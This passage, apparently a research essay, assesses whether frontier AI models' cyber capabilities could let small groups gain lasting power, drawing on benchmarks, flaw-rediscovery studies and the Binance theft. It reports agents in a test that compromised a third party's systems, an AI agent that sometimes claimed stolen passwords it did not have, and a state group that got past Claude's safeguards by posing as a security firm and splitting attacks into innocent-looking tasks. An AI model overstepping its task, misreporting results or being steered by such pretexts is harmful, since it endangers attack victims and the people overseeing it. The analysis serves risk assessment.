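Those benchmarks mostly start from a flaw that somebody else has found. OpenAI's security experts ran a harder test, in which Astra itself had to find flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and combine them into a complete attack. It had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. The experts monitored the test for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

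Astra took 29 hours to break through a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that in the finished version, opening a file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer outside the sandbox. In a second attack, on the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. This attack would be useful only to someone who could already run programs on the machine.

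The security company Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of products and got more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let someone with network access to the server run commands on it. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's browser exploits worked only because the testers had turned off the sandbox.

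This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result. OpenAI may have put in more effort, since it let dozens of copies work on one target for more than a day. The two results may also reflect different definitions of "fully hardened". One success against one browser does not mean that Astra could get into any hardened product on request.

### Moving through a network

Britain's AI Security Institute tests what happens after an intruder gets into the first machine. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an AI model to find and use. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to capture completely, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the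 range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

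Both ranges are small, and no one defends them. The model starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Failure under such easy conditions would be strong evidence that the model could not do the same against a defended network, but success would not show that it could. The institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

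Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts, it has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. In a simulation, a failed attempt uses up only computing time, but in a bank the first failure might alert the security team, who would cut off the machine, change the passwords and leave the intruder to start again from outside. Irregular's results suggest that avoiding detection is a weak point. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the company's short network-attack tasks but in only 52 per cent of attempts at its evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

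However, many real networks resemble the undefended ranges. A small clinic, for example, may have no security staff and nobody who reads the alerts. Testing has also led to a real break-in. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents that were supposed to be taking the ExploitGym test compromised a third party's systems.

People who use these models for defence report that the models still need direction. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests, based on early users' experience, that much may depend on how well people steer the models and check their results. The British government warns in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use. Astra attacked the browser unaided, so human direction is not always necessary, but an expert who steered the model away from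 dead ends would presumably succeed sooner.

### Secret code and unfamiliar software

Most of these tests supply the source code. That is realistic for Linux, Firefox or V8, whose code anyone can download. But many companies keep their source code secret and sell only the compiled program, a long series of processor instructions that is hard for people to read. Specialists can work out what the program does from these instructions, which is called reverse engineering.

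Keeping source code secret now gives less protection than it did. OpenAI tested Astra on 262 compiled programs without their source code, made from 19 privately written programs that could not have been in its training data. With four tries at each task, Astra solved 99.2 per cent, against 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks tested how well it understood the programs, so the result does not measure how many flaws it would find in them. But in Irregular's tests, Astra reverse-engineered parts of an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app change or delete text messages without permission. A program that runs only on its owner's servers is harder to study, because outsiders have no copy and can only send it requests and watch the replies.

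Schneier and Lie argue that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which is full of popular open-source code. They may do worse on the software in medical devices, power stations and regional banks. An attacker who knows such systems well could make up for that weakness, and might succeed where Anthropic's own engineers would not know what to look for.

On the other hand, obscure software is often badly protected. One reader of Schneier on Security asked whether anyone would need a Mythos-level model to find bugs in it. The security company Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, thinks public models can probably already exploit software that is less hardened than V8, though ExploitBench did not test this. The published tests concentrate on browsers, Linux and popular open-source programs, so they give little idea of whether, in a hospital, poor protection helps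 an attacker more than unfamiliar software hinders them.

### Most things, or many flaws

There is now very good evidence that the strongest models find many real flaws in code they are given. Given the source code, these models can also write exploits for a large share of known flaws, and at least one has broken into a current browser without human help.

The claim "could break into most things" goes beyond that. Irregular's challenges come closest to testing it directly, and Astra failed 140 of the 226. The challenges are not a random sample of the world's software, and later models or longer searches would probably do better. But some of the successes, such as the one with the text messages, fell well short of taking over a device.

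A low success rate is less of a problem for an attacker who will accept any target than for one who needs a particular target. A criminal who tries a method that works 5 per cent of the time on a thousand hospitals could expect to get into about fifty. Someone who needs the records of one particular hospital would probably fail with the same method. The tests so far suggest that attackers who will accept any target are in a strong position, but power over everyone would require getting into nearly any chosen target, including well-defended ones. The AI Security Institute is now building ranges with active defences, which should give a first measure of how often a model can break into defended targets.

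## From break-ins to lasting power

An intruder who breaks into a chosen target controls some of its computers until the owner notices. Turning that control into power over a company or government takes several more steps, and skill with software helps with only some of them.

Suppose five people with an unrestricted model want their government to drop a criminal investigation into their business, and they have got into the office network of the company that runs the electricity grid. They first have to decide whether the grid is the right target, since the minister in charge may care more about private emails than about a blackout. If they stay with the grid, they need to learn which machines operate the switches and what the engineers do by hand when those machines fail. That could take months, and they have to stay hidden the whole time. They also have to cause the right amount of disruption.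 A flicker wouldn't frighten anyone, but a week without power in winter could kill people and make it impossible for any minister to give in.

Making the threat also puts their access at risk. To be believed, the five must show that they have access, and the grid company will then start looking for it. Even if the government gives in, they have won only one concession. For lasting power, they would have to be able to do the same next year, after the company has rebuilt its network and the police have spent a year looking for them.

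### The sceptics in security studies

Scholars of international security were debating these obstacles long before AI could do any of the work. Much of the debate concerns Stuxnet, a computer virus discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) argues that building a weapon to break one particular kind of machine was so complicated that attack looked harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assumed. Lindsay therefore expected cyber weapons to add slightly to the power that strong actors already have over weak ones, whereas many people had taken Stuxnet as a sign that anonymous attackers could now use software to cripple much stronger opponents.

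Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), gives a more general reason for doubt. He classes hacking as subversion, which means secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system to turn it against its owner. A hacker does to a computer network roughly what an undercover spy does to an institution. Unlike an army, which can keep fighting after the enemy has seen it, both usually fail once discovered, because the victim can arrest the spy, or delete the malware and patch the flaw.

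The need for secrecy forces an attacker to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity is how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is how much the attacker controls the systems and the effects of tampering with them. More of one tends to mean less of the other two, and Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise two at most.

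In the grid example, if the five hurry, they have less time to study the equipment and are more likely to make a mistake or get caught. If they break into ten more power companies, ten more security teams might find them. To black out one ministry but spare the hospital next door, they need longer to prepare and must keep the effect small. Even Stuxnet's makers lost some control of it. It spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it.

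Maschmeyer tested the theory on Russia's conflict with Ukraine, which included five major disruptive cyber operations. Russia, a leading cyber power, had been attacking a much weaker neighbour for several years, so hacking should have shifted the balance of power there if it could do so anywhere. He found that the trade-off limited what Russia gained. Russia sent its army to invade Ukraine in February 2022, a few months after he published the article.

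Other scholars expect more from hacking. Richard Harknett and Max Smeets, whom Maschmeyer quotes, wrote in 2020 that cyber campaigns "can be pivotal in world affairs" without any military violence. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

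If that is right, it makes a coup harder and weakens the worry, raised on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a tiny group could disrupt a country's systems at a decisive moment. The group could prepare years ahead to avoid hurrying on the day, but it would then have to keep its access through years of patches, password changes and replaced machines.

Smeets thinks hacking can be useful, but he doubts that many states can do it well. His book *No Shortcuts* (2022) lists what a military cyber force needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that coordinates them. He considers people the most important. A force needs translators, testers, system administrators and lawyers as well as hackers, and a government that buys exploits without hiring these people gains very little.

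### What changes when AI agents do the skilled work

When Maschmeyer and Smeets wrote, skilled people did nearly all of this work. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do a good part of it, and they ease some of the limits much more than others.

Speed should improve most. Hackers can spend months learning how a complex system works and writing code to exploit it. The strongest models can do much of that in hours or days, and could read a year's worth of stolen engineering manuals overnight. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer writing for the news site iNews24, cites a case that Google made public in September, in which an attacker who had got into a cloud service used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. But some delays don't depend on labour, and the five may have to wait for an engineer with the right password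 to log in.

Attacking many targets at once gets easier too, although the risk of discovery still grows with the number of victims. Suppose each victim has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the intrusion in a given month, independently of the others. An intruder in one company has a 98 per cent chance of going unnoticed that month. In a hundred companies, the chance that nobody notices is 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13 per cent. One discovery can expose the other intrusions if they use the same exploit and malware. Human teams reuse their tools because new ones are expensive. Agents could write a different set for each victim, so that a discovery at one company would do little to help the others find theirs.

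That would not make any single intrusion harder to notice. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and defenders can use their own agents to read the alerts.

Agents probably improve attackers' speed more than their control. They could rehearse the attack on a simulation of the grid, but it would be only as good as the intruders' knowledge of the equipment, some of which may be decades old and poorly documented. Agents also create a new way to lose control. Maschmeyer compares runaway computer viruses to spies who behave erratically or defect, and the comparison fits agents even better, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face incident.

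The biggest change for a small group may be that five people who trust one another could run an operation without hundreds of staff, any of whom might talk to a journalist. The five would still have to choose their targets and judge whether a minister would give in. A model can advise them, but they would get few chances to learn from a mistake.

AI labour does least to help a group survive the response to its attack. A government that identifies the five can arrest them, freeze their money and seize their computers, and extra copies of the model will not stop it. A state, by contrast, can use its own territory and police to protect its hackers. This supports Lindsay's view that the strong gain most, at least for attacks that the victim is bound to notice.

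### How often attackers use flaws that AI found

Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws found with the help of AI, which may suggest that these flaws are not yet giving them great power. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared 1,061 such published flaws with the company's list of flaws that it has evidence attackers have used. By the end of June, 14 of the 1,061 were on the list, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of all flaws.

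VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by early November. Attackers had used two of them, or 0.45 per cent. At the general rate, they would have used about six. The gap is small and may close, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months after a flaw becomes public.

These numbers are fairly good evidence against the fear that using AI to find many more flaws would quickly lead to many more attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers began using about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped the danger relative to the evidence so far, though he does not call it imaginary.

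VulnCheck's figures reveal much less about a capable holder who keeps quiet. VulnCheck can count only published flaws, and most of these became public because somebody wanted them fixed. If an intelligence agency had used a strong model to find fifty flaws, told nobody, and used two of them against a few foreign embassies that never noticed, the figures would be the same.

Secret use before publication is also common. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, and for 23 per cent of them (about 116), there is evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication. Some of the attackers may have used AI to find those flaws, but they had no reason to announce it. A single exploit may be enough if it works against the right target, and the largest theft of 2026 was apparently carried out without a new one.

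### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. They had been preparing since June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who the engineer worked with (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

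One of those colleagues was looking for a new job and in September got a message from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. Several rounds of interviews followed, including a video call with the "chief executive", and then a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software missed it, and the attackers removed traces of how they had got in.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises payments. They took almost $400 million in the first transactions, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Binance lost time because it had no procedure for cutting off that kind of access and had to invent one during the attack, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’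 led to $6.3 billion theft*.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. Nobody has confirmed whether the attackers had their own AI. Lee thinks they probably did, given how well defended Binance was, but that is a guess. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the attack was Binance's own AI. A company that gives an AI tool wide access to its systems may also be giving that access to whoever takes over an employee's laptop.

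The theft fits the sceptics' account in some ways. The attackers spent nearly five months on reconnaissance and depended on an engineer who happened to want a new job. Binance says it stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean groups in 2026. Agents could make this kind of work much cheaper, since they could approach thousands of engineers at once and keep up a plausible conversation with each. If one approach in 58 succeeds, a group that makes a thousand should expect about 17 successes, unless defenders get better at spotting the approaches.

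The theft also shows why stealing money avoids much of Maschmeyer's trade-off. The attackers needed secrecy only until the transfers began and control only until the money had left. Binance discovered the theft too late to undo most of it, whereas a grid company that discovers an intruder can still prevent a blackout.

Getting away with the money took more work. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic tracked about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, and Binance and its partners still froze about $2.85 billion. Five people without a state to shelter them would probably have kept less, and might well have gone to prison.

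The theft made the attackers much richer but gave them no lasting control over Binance. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company promised to cover its customers' losses and said it had replenished 98 per cent of the affected token assets by 31 October. Binance also rebuilt or replaced the systems that the attackers had used.

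### A spying campaign run by AI agents

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

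The operators built a system that split each attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve moving from exploring a network to breaking into it.

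This is direct evidence that agents can relax Smeets's limit on people, and it came from a public model much weaker than Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence of success, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret find, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic did not publish technical traces that would have let outsiders verify its account, and some security researchers complained.

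Anthropic caught the group because the group was using Anthropic's own service. If the attackers worked for an AI developer or had stolen a model's weights, the victims would have to notice the intrusion themselves.

### What a small group could plausibly gain

A small group with a strong model could gain most from spying. Maschmeyer's theory does not cover spying, since his article deals only with operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage a system. A spy who only copies files does not have to produce a controlled effect, and the victim may never have a reason to look for an intruder. AI agents can also read everything they steal, so five people could follow the private correspondence of a few hundred officials, which would once have taken a large staff of analysts.

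Knowledge gained from a break-in can stay very valuable for a long time. A company that read its regulator's emails would know which inspections were coming and which arguments had failed, and it could profit from this for years without threatening anyone. Blackmail would give it more direct influence, but each victim would learn that somebody had their secrets and might go to the police.

Theft is also plausible, as Binance's experience shows, though a group without a state's protection would have trouble keeping stolen billions. Smaller thefts would be easier to hide and could still pay for a lot of computing power.

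Attackers could plausibly disrupt weakly defended targets. A group that can break into many small hospitals could halt treatment at some of them for days, and people might die. Criminals already lock organisations out of their own files and often collect a ransom for restoring access. Shutting down a particular well-defended system at a particular hour, with no unwanted effects, is much harder. Even if the attack worked, the owners would start repairs at once.

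Political control is the least plausible kind of lasting power for a small group acting alone. To govern, the group needs officials, soldiers and judges to keep obeying it, and access to their computers does not secure their obedience. Neither Russia's operations in Ukraine nor the Binance theft gave the attackers such obedience.

The danger is greater if the group already controls part of a state. Plotters who command some troops might only need to cut off the other commanders' communications for a few hours and learn from stolen messages who would resist. The troops would then provide the physical force that hacking cannot, and the plotters would not need access to the hacked systems beyond the first day.

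## Whether rivals soon find the same flaws

If someone uses an unrestricted model to build a secret stock of exploits, those exploits can stop working if other people search the same software and get its flaws patched. How long the stock lasts depends on how soon those people get an equally good model and whether that model finds the same flaws.

Suppose a group has used an AI model to find a hundred flaws in the software that large hospitals use, and has told nobody. Four months later, the hospitals' suppliers get a model just as good. If that model finds the same flaws, the suppliers can patch them and the group can no longer use them to get in. If it finds different ones, the group can still get in after the suppliers patch those, even though it no longer has the better model.

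Several organisations now measure how fast other models catch up with the best. There is much less evidence on whether rivals find the same flaws, and most of it dates from when people did the searching.

### Rediscovery before AI

Suppose that each year other people find and report a constant share *c* of the flaws that are still secret in a stock. After *t* years, the share still secret is (1 − *c*)ᵗ. If *c* is 10 per cent, a stock of 100 secret flaws shrinks to 90 after one year, 81 after two and about 35 after ten. The stock halves in ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *c*) years, so its half-life at 10 per cent is about six and a half years.

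In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 exploits that a private group had built up between 2002 and 2016. Researchers rarely get to study a real stock like this. Ablon and Bogart treated the group as a stand-in for a state agency and calculated, for each year, the share of the group's flaws that outsiders had found and made public. The median was 5.7 per cent. At that rate, outsiders would take almost twelve years to find and publish half of the flaws in a stock.

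Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties had independently reported the same serious flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate report. Herr and colleagues had first estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were rediscovered each year, a rate at which half would be found again within three to four years. They lowered this estimate after learning that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own testing software, or from one person who had reported the same flaw twice.

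| Where the flaws came from | Yearly rediscovery | Half-life | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The private group's stock | 5.7% | 11.8 years | 75% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 6.1 years | 56% |
| All four programs together | 12.7% | 5.1 years | 51% |
| Android | 21.9% | 2.8 years | 29% |

The two studies probably got different results because they looked at different kinds of flaw. The private group kept flaws that were good enough for real operations, while the reports on Chrome and Android include many that are easier to find. Figures that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. People had reported 16.9 per cent of the most serious flaws more than once, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two tiers of severity.

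Both rates are probably too low. Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only if that person came forward before the patch, since there is little reason to report a flaw afterwards. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The RAND figure is a median, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it. The same data give an average exploit life of 6.9 years, which on a curve of this shape means a half-life of just under five years, close to the estimate of Herr and colleagues.

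Neither study can show whether a rival agency has secretly found the same flaw, which is what a spy agency would most like to know. Ablon says in her slides for the Black Hat security conference that the ideal would be to compare several private stocks of flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar criticism of the RAND study. If American and Chinese agencies both held a flaw for ten years and never told anyone, the study would count it as never rediscovered.

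### Rescorla's question

Low rediscovery rates cast doubt on whether searching for flaws does any good. Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, raised this question in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, which he circulated in 2004. If a program contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, patching one hardly hinders an attacker, who would probably have found a different one. Attackers can also learn from the patch where to look on every machine that has not installed it.

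Rescorla looked for signs that searchers were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, people should have found flaws in a given program less often as it aged. He could not rule out a constant rate from the data, so he had no good evidence that finding flaws was making software safer.

Critics replied that Rescorla had assumed what he set out to show. Christopher Cramer (2004), for example, objected on the Bugtraq mailing list that Rescorla took the chance of rediscovery to be close to zero for most flaws. Rescorla had a good reply to anyone who thinks rediscovery is common. In an email that Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) quotes, he asked why obvious errors survive for so long in popular programs if two people who check the same code will find the same mistakes.

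Andy Ozment later found better evidence for the critics in a dissertation at Cambridge. It showed that the rate at which flaws were discovered in OpenBSD was falling, and gave strong anecdotal evidence that people working separately find the same flaws. But OpenBSD's developers care unusually strongly about security. Flaws might never become scarce in a program whose owners add new code faster than anyone checks it.

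A search by a strong AI model can also leave serious flaws for others to find. GPT-6 Cyber found serious flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla had searched it with Mythos Preview. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company Aisle, says his company can still find zero-days in programs that Mythos has already searched. One of his examples is FreeBSD, an operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase the model. Fort sells a competing service, but the flaws have public CVE numbers, so anyone can look them up.

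Ablon points out that a low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are extremely common or just that they are hard to find. Suppliers would like to know which, because they might eventually fix fifty well-hidden flaws but could never keep up with fifty thousand.

### Three models and the same code

In November 2026, the security company Echo published the most direct test of whether current models find the same flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three models used the same harness, and Echo checked their findings in the same way.

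The three models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

On these numbers, an issue found by one model had about a 16 per cent chance of also being found by a given other model. The 100 issues had one finder each, the 20 had two and the last had three, which makes 143 findings. Two other models could have matched each finding, so there were 286 possible matches. Of these, 46 occurred (46 ÷ 286 is about 16 per cent), with two for each of the 20 shared issues and six for the one that all three models found.

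One can also estimate how many issues all three models missed. The statistician Anne Chao devised a method for ecologists, who want to know how many species a survey has overlooked. If most of the species appear in only one observer's notes, there must be many that nobody saw. For three observers, Chao's estimate of the total is the number seen, plus two-thirds of the square of the number seen once divided by twice the number seen twice:

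121 + (2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 288

If that is right, the three projects contained about 288 issues, and the best models from two American companies and one Chinese company together missed more than half of them. Chao's formula normally gives a lower bound, because issues that are especially hard to find barely affect the counts. The estimate could still be too high here if each model specialises in a different kind of flaw, since the formula assumes that a model is no less likely to find a flaw when another model has found it.

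Echo's pattern looks much like chance. If each model had picked 48 issues at random from a pool of 288, about 100 issues would have one finder, 20 would have two and one would have three. The estimate of 288 relies on the counts for one and two finders, so only the count for three is an independent check, and a single issue is weak evidence.

Three projects are also a small sample. Echo has not named them because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't check the results. Echo also has a commercial interest. Its co-founder Eylam Milner used the findings to argue that customers need to validate flaws and deliver fixes continuously, as well as run several models.

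The 121 issues are also only potential flaws. The models rated 55 of them as high or critical, and further tests confirmed that severity for only 31. If some of the 121 are not real flaws, the true overlap is probably higher than 16 per cent, because two models seldom report the same false flaw. An attacker would care mainly about the 31 confirmed as serious, and the overlap among those could be quite different.

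Another company got a similar result with other models. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared Claude, GLM-5, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6 on two codebases and found that each caught different kinds of flaw. Claude was best at reasoning about a program's overall design, and GLM-5 was best at following data through it. Gemma4 did well at spotting suspicious lines in a small set of files.

### A hint changes the odds

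Models agree much more when someone shows them where to look. Anthropic had used a flaw in FreeBSD to showcase Mythos Preview. When Aisle gave the relevant code to eight models, including small ones, all eight spotted the flaw, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this does not mean a cheap model would find the flaw if it had to search a whole large program.

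An attacker may need only a small hint to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy is a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, Willison reported Madhavapeddy's account that strangers were probing a website for a flaw within about ten minutes of somebody sharing a patch for discussion. Madhavapeddy then showed that his own AI agents could find a flaw from a hint like that. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

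The holder of an exploit benefits greatly from keeping it secret. Without a clue to where the flaw is, a rival's model may search the same program and miss it. If the holder uses the exploit and the victim works out roughly which part of the program the intruder came through, even a much weaker model may find the flaw.

### Searching the same program again

Echo's test does not show why the models found different flaws. Each model may consistently miss certain kinds of flaws, or they may have found different ones by chance. How long a flaw stays secret depends heavily on which explanation is right.

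If searches miss flaws through bad luck, each new search has another chance of finding them. At 16 per cent per search, a rival would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.84³) of finding a given flaw in three searches and an 83 per cent chance in ten. If searches miss flaws because of blind spots, the rival's model will either find the flaw the first time or never find it, so ten searches are no better than one.

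To test whether rivals would find the same flaws, researchers could have one model search a whole project many times and compare the lists of flaws it finds, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest published work is Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 three times each on flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and another in Botan, an encryption library, every time. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the old OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did.

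GPT-5.4's three failures look like a blind spot, though a model with a 16 per cent chance of success on each try would also fail three times in a row 59 per cent of the time. Vidoc also already knew about the flaws it was trying to reproduce. Luck seems to have played a larger part in Anthropic's original thousand runs on OpenBSD.

Some practitioners already act as if both explanations were partly true. One, named Dennison, told SC Media UK that people should run more than one model, and that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once. Echo's search cost about $22 with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and $303 with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so ten searches with GLM-5.3 would have cost less than one with Mythos 5.1.

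If searches really are independent, and each has a 16 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, then one thorough search a year by people who report what they find would uncover about half of a secret stock of flaws in four years. Ten such searches a year would do so in under five months. Popular programs probably get that much attention now. By the time the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind many websites, patched two dangerous flaws in October 2026, more than one security firm had reported them, although it is unclear whether any two had found the same one. A billing program that only a few hospitals use may get no thorough search, and an exploit for it could keep working for many years.

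### How long a lead in models lasts

Mythos Preview's lead over other companies' best models was short. Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead of trend, which implied that a typical leading model would reach the same level around November 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI reached that level sooner, with GPT-6 Astra in September.

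Open-weight models matter more for exclusivity, because once one catches up, anyone with enough computing power can use it. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models. The two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

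The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), said the model had largely caught up with Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. That judgement was about general performance, and Kimi K3 was much further behind in tests of hacking ability. British and American government testers gave it ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, it scored 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. It never gained the ability to run any command it chose, while the American models did so on 20 of the flaws.

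The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warned that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models, because it relied on ExploitBench alone, while the others were based on a wider range of tasks. ExploitBench measures only how well a model writes exploits, so the result reveals little about how well Kimi K3 finds flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described the result as consistent with the British estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap.

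In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, after training it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5:

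| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for Chrome's engine) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits written, six-hour limit) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 therefore matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws only about two months after the American model appeared, but it was well behind at exploiting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 per cent on CyberGym, close to the other two models, so the test may no longer separate the strongest models.

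A developer's own figures may also overstate a model's ability. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it much weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that could not have been in its training data.

Anthropic, which had no reason to overstate a competitor's abilities, tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks from its own benchmark. Willison quotes its researchers as reporting that the model took full control of a program in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. A little over four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, an open-weight model had nearly matched it on this test. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights for anyone to download after two weeks of safety tests with selected partners.

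Rivals can also make up for a weaker model with a better harness, the software around the model. Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, measured how well different systems find flaws without raising false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 37 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent with Semgrep's own harness. SC Media UK reports Semgrep's caution that this was one run on one dataset.

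A gap of four to seven months can persist because the leading companies keep improving their models. When GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Mythos 5 and was about to release Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can therefore keep its lead over open-weight models by continuing to improve its own, unless somebody steals a model or gets unauthorised access to one.

Even a short lead may have lasting effects. At the old rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent a year, other people would find only about 8 per cent of a secret stock of flaws in seven months. Someone who spent those months collecting exploits could keep using most of them after everyone else had caught up. AI has surely raised the rate for popular software, but nobody has measured by how much.

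### A flaw found by a beginner

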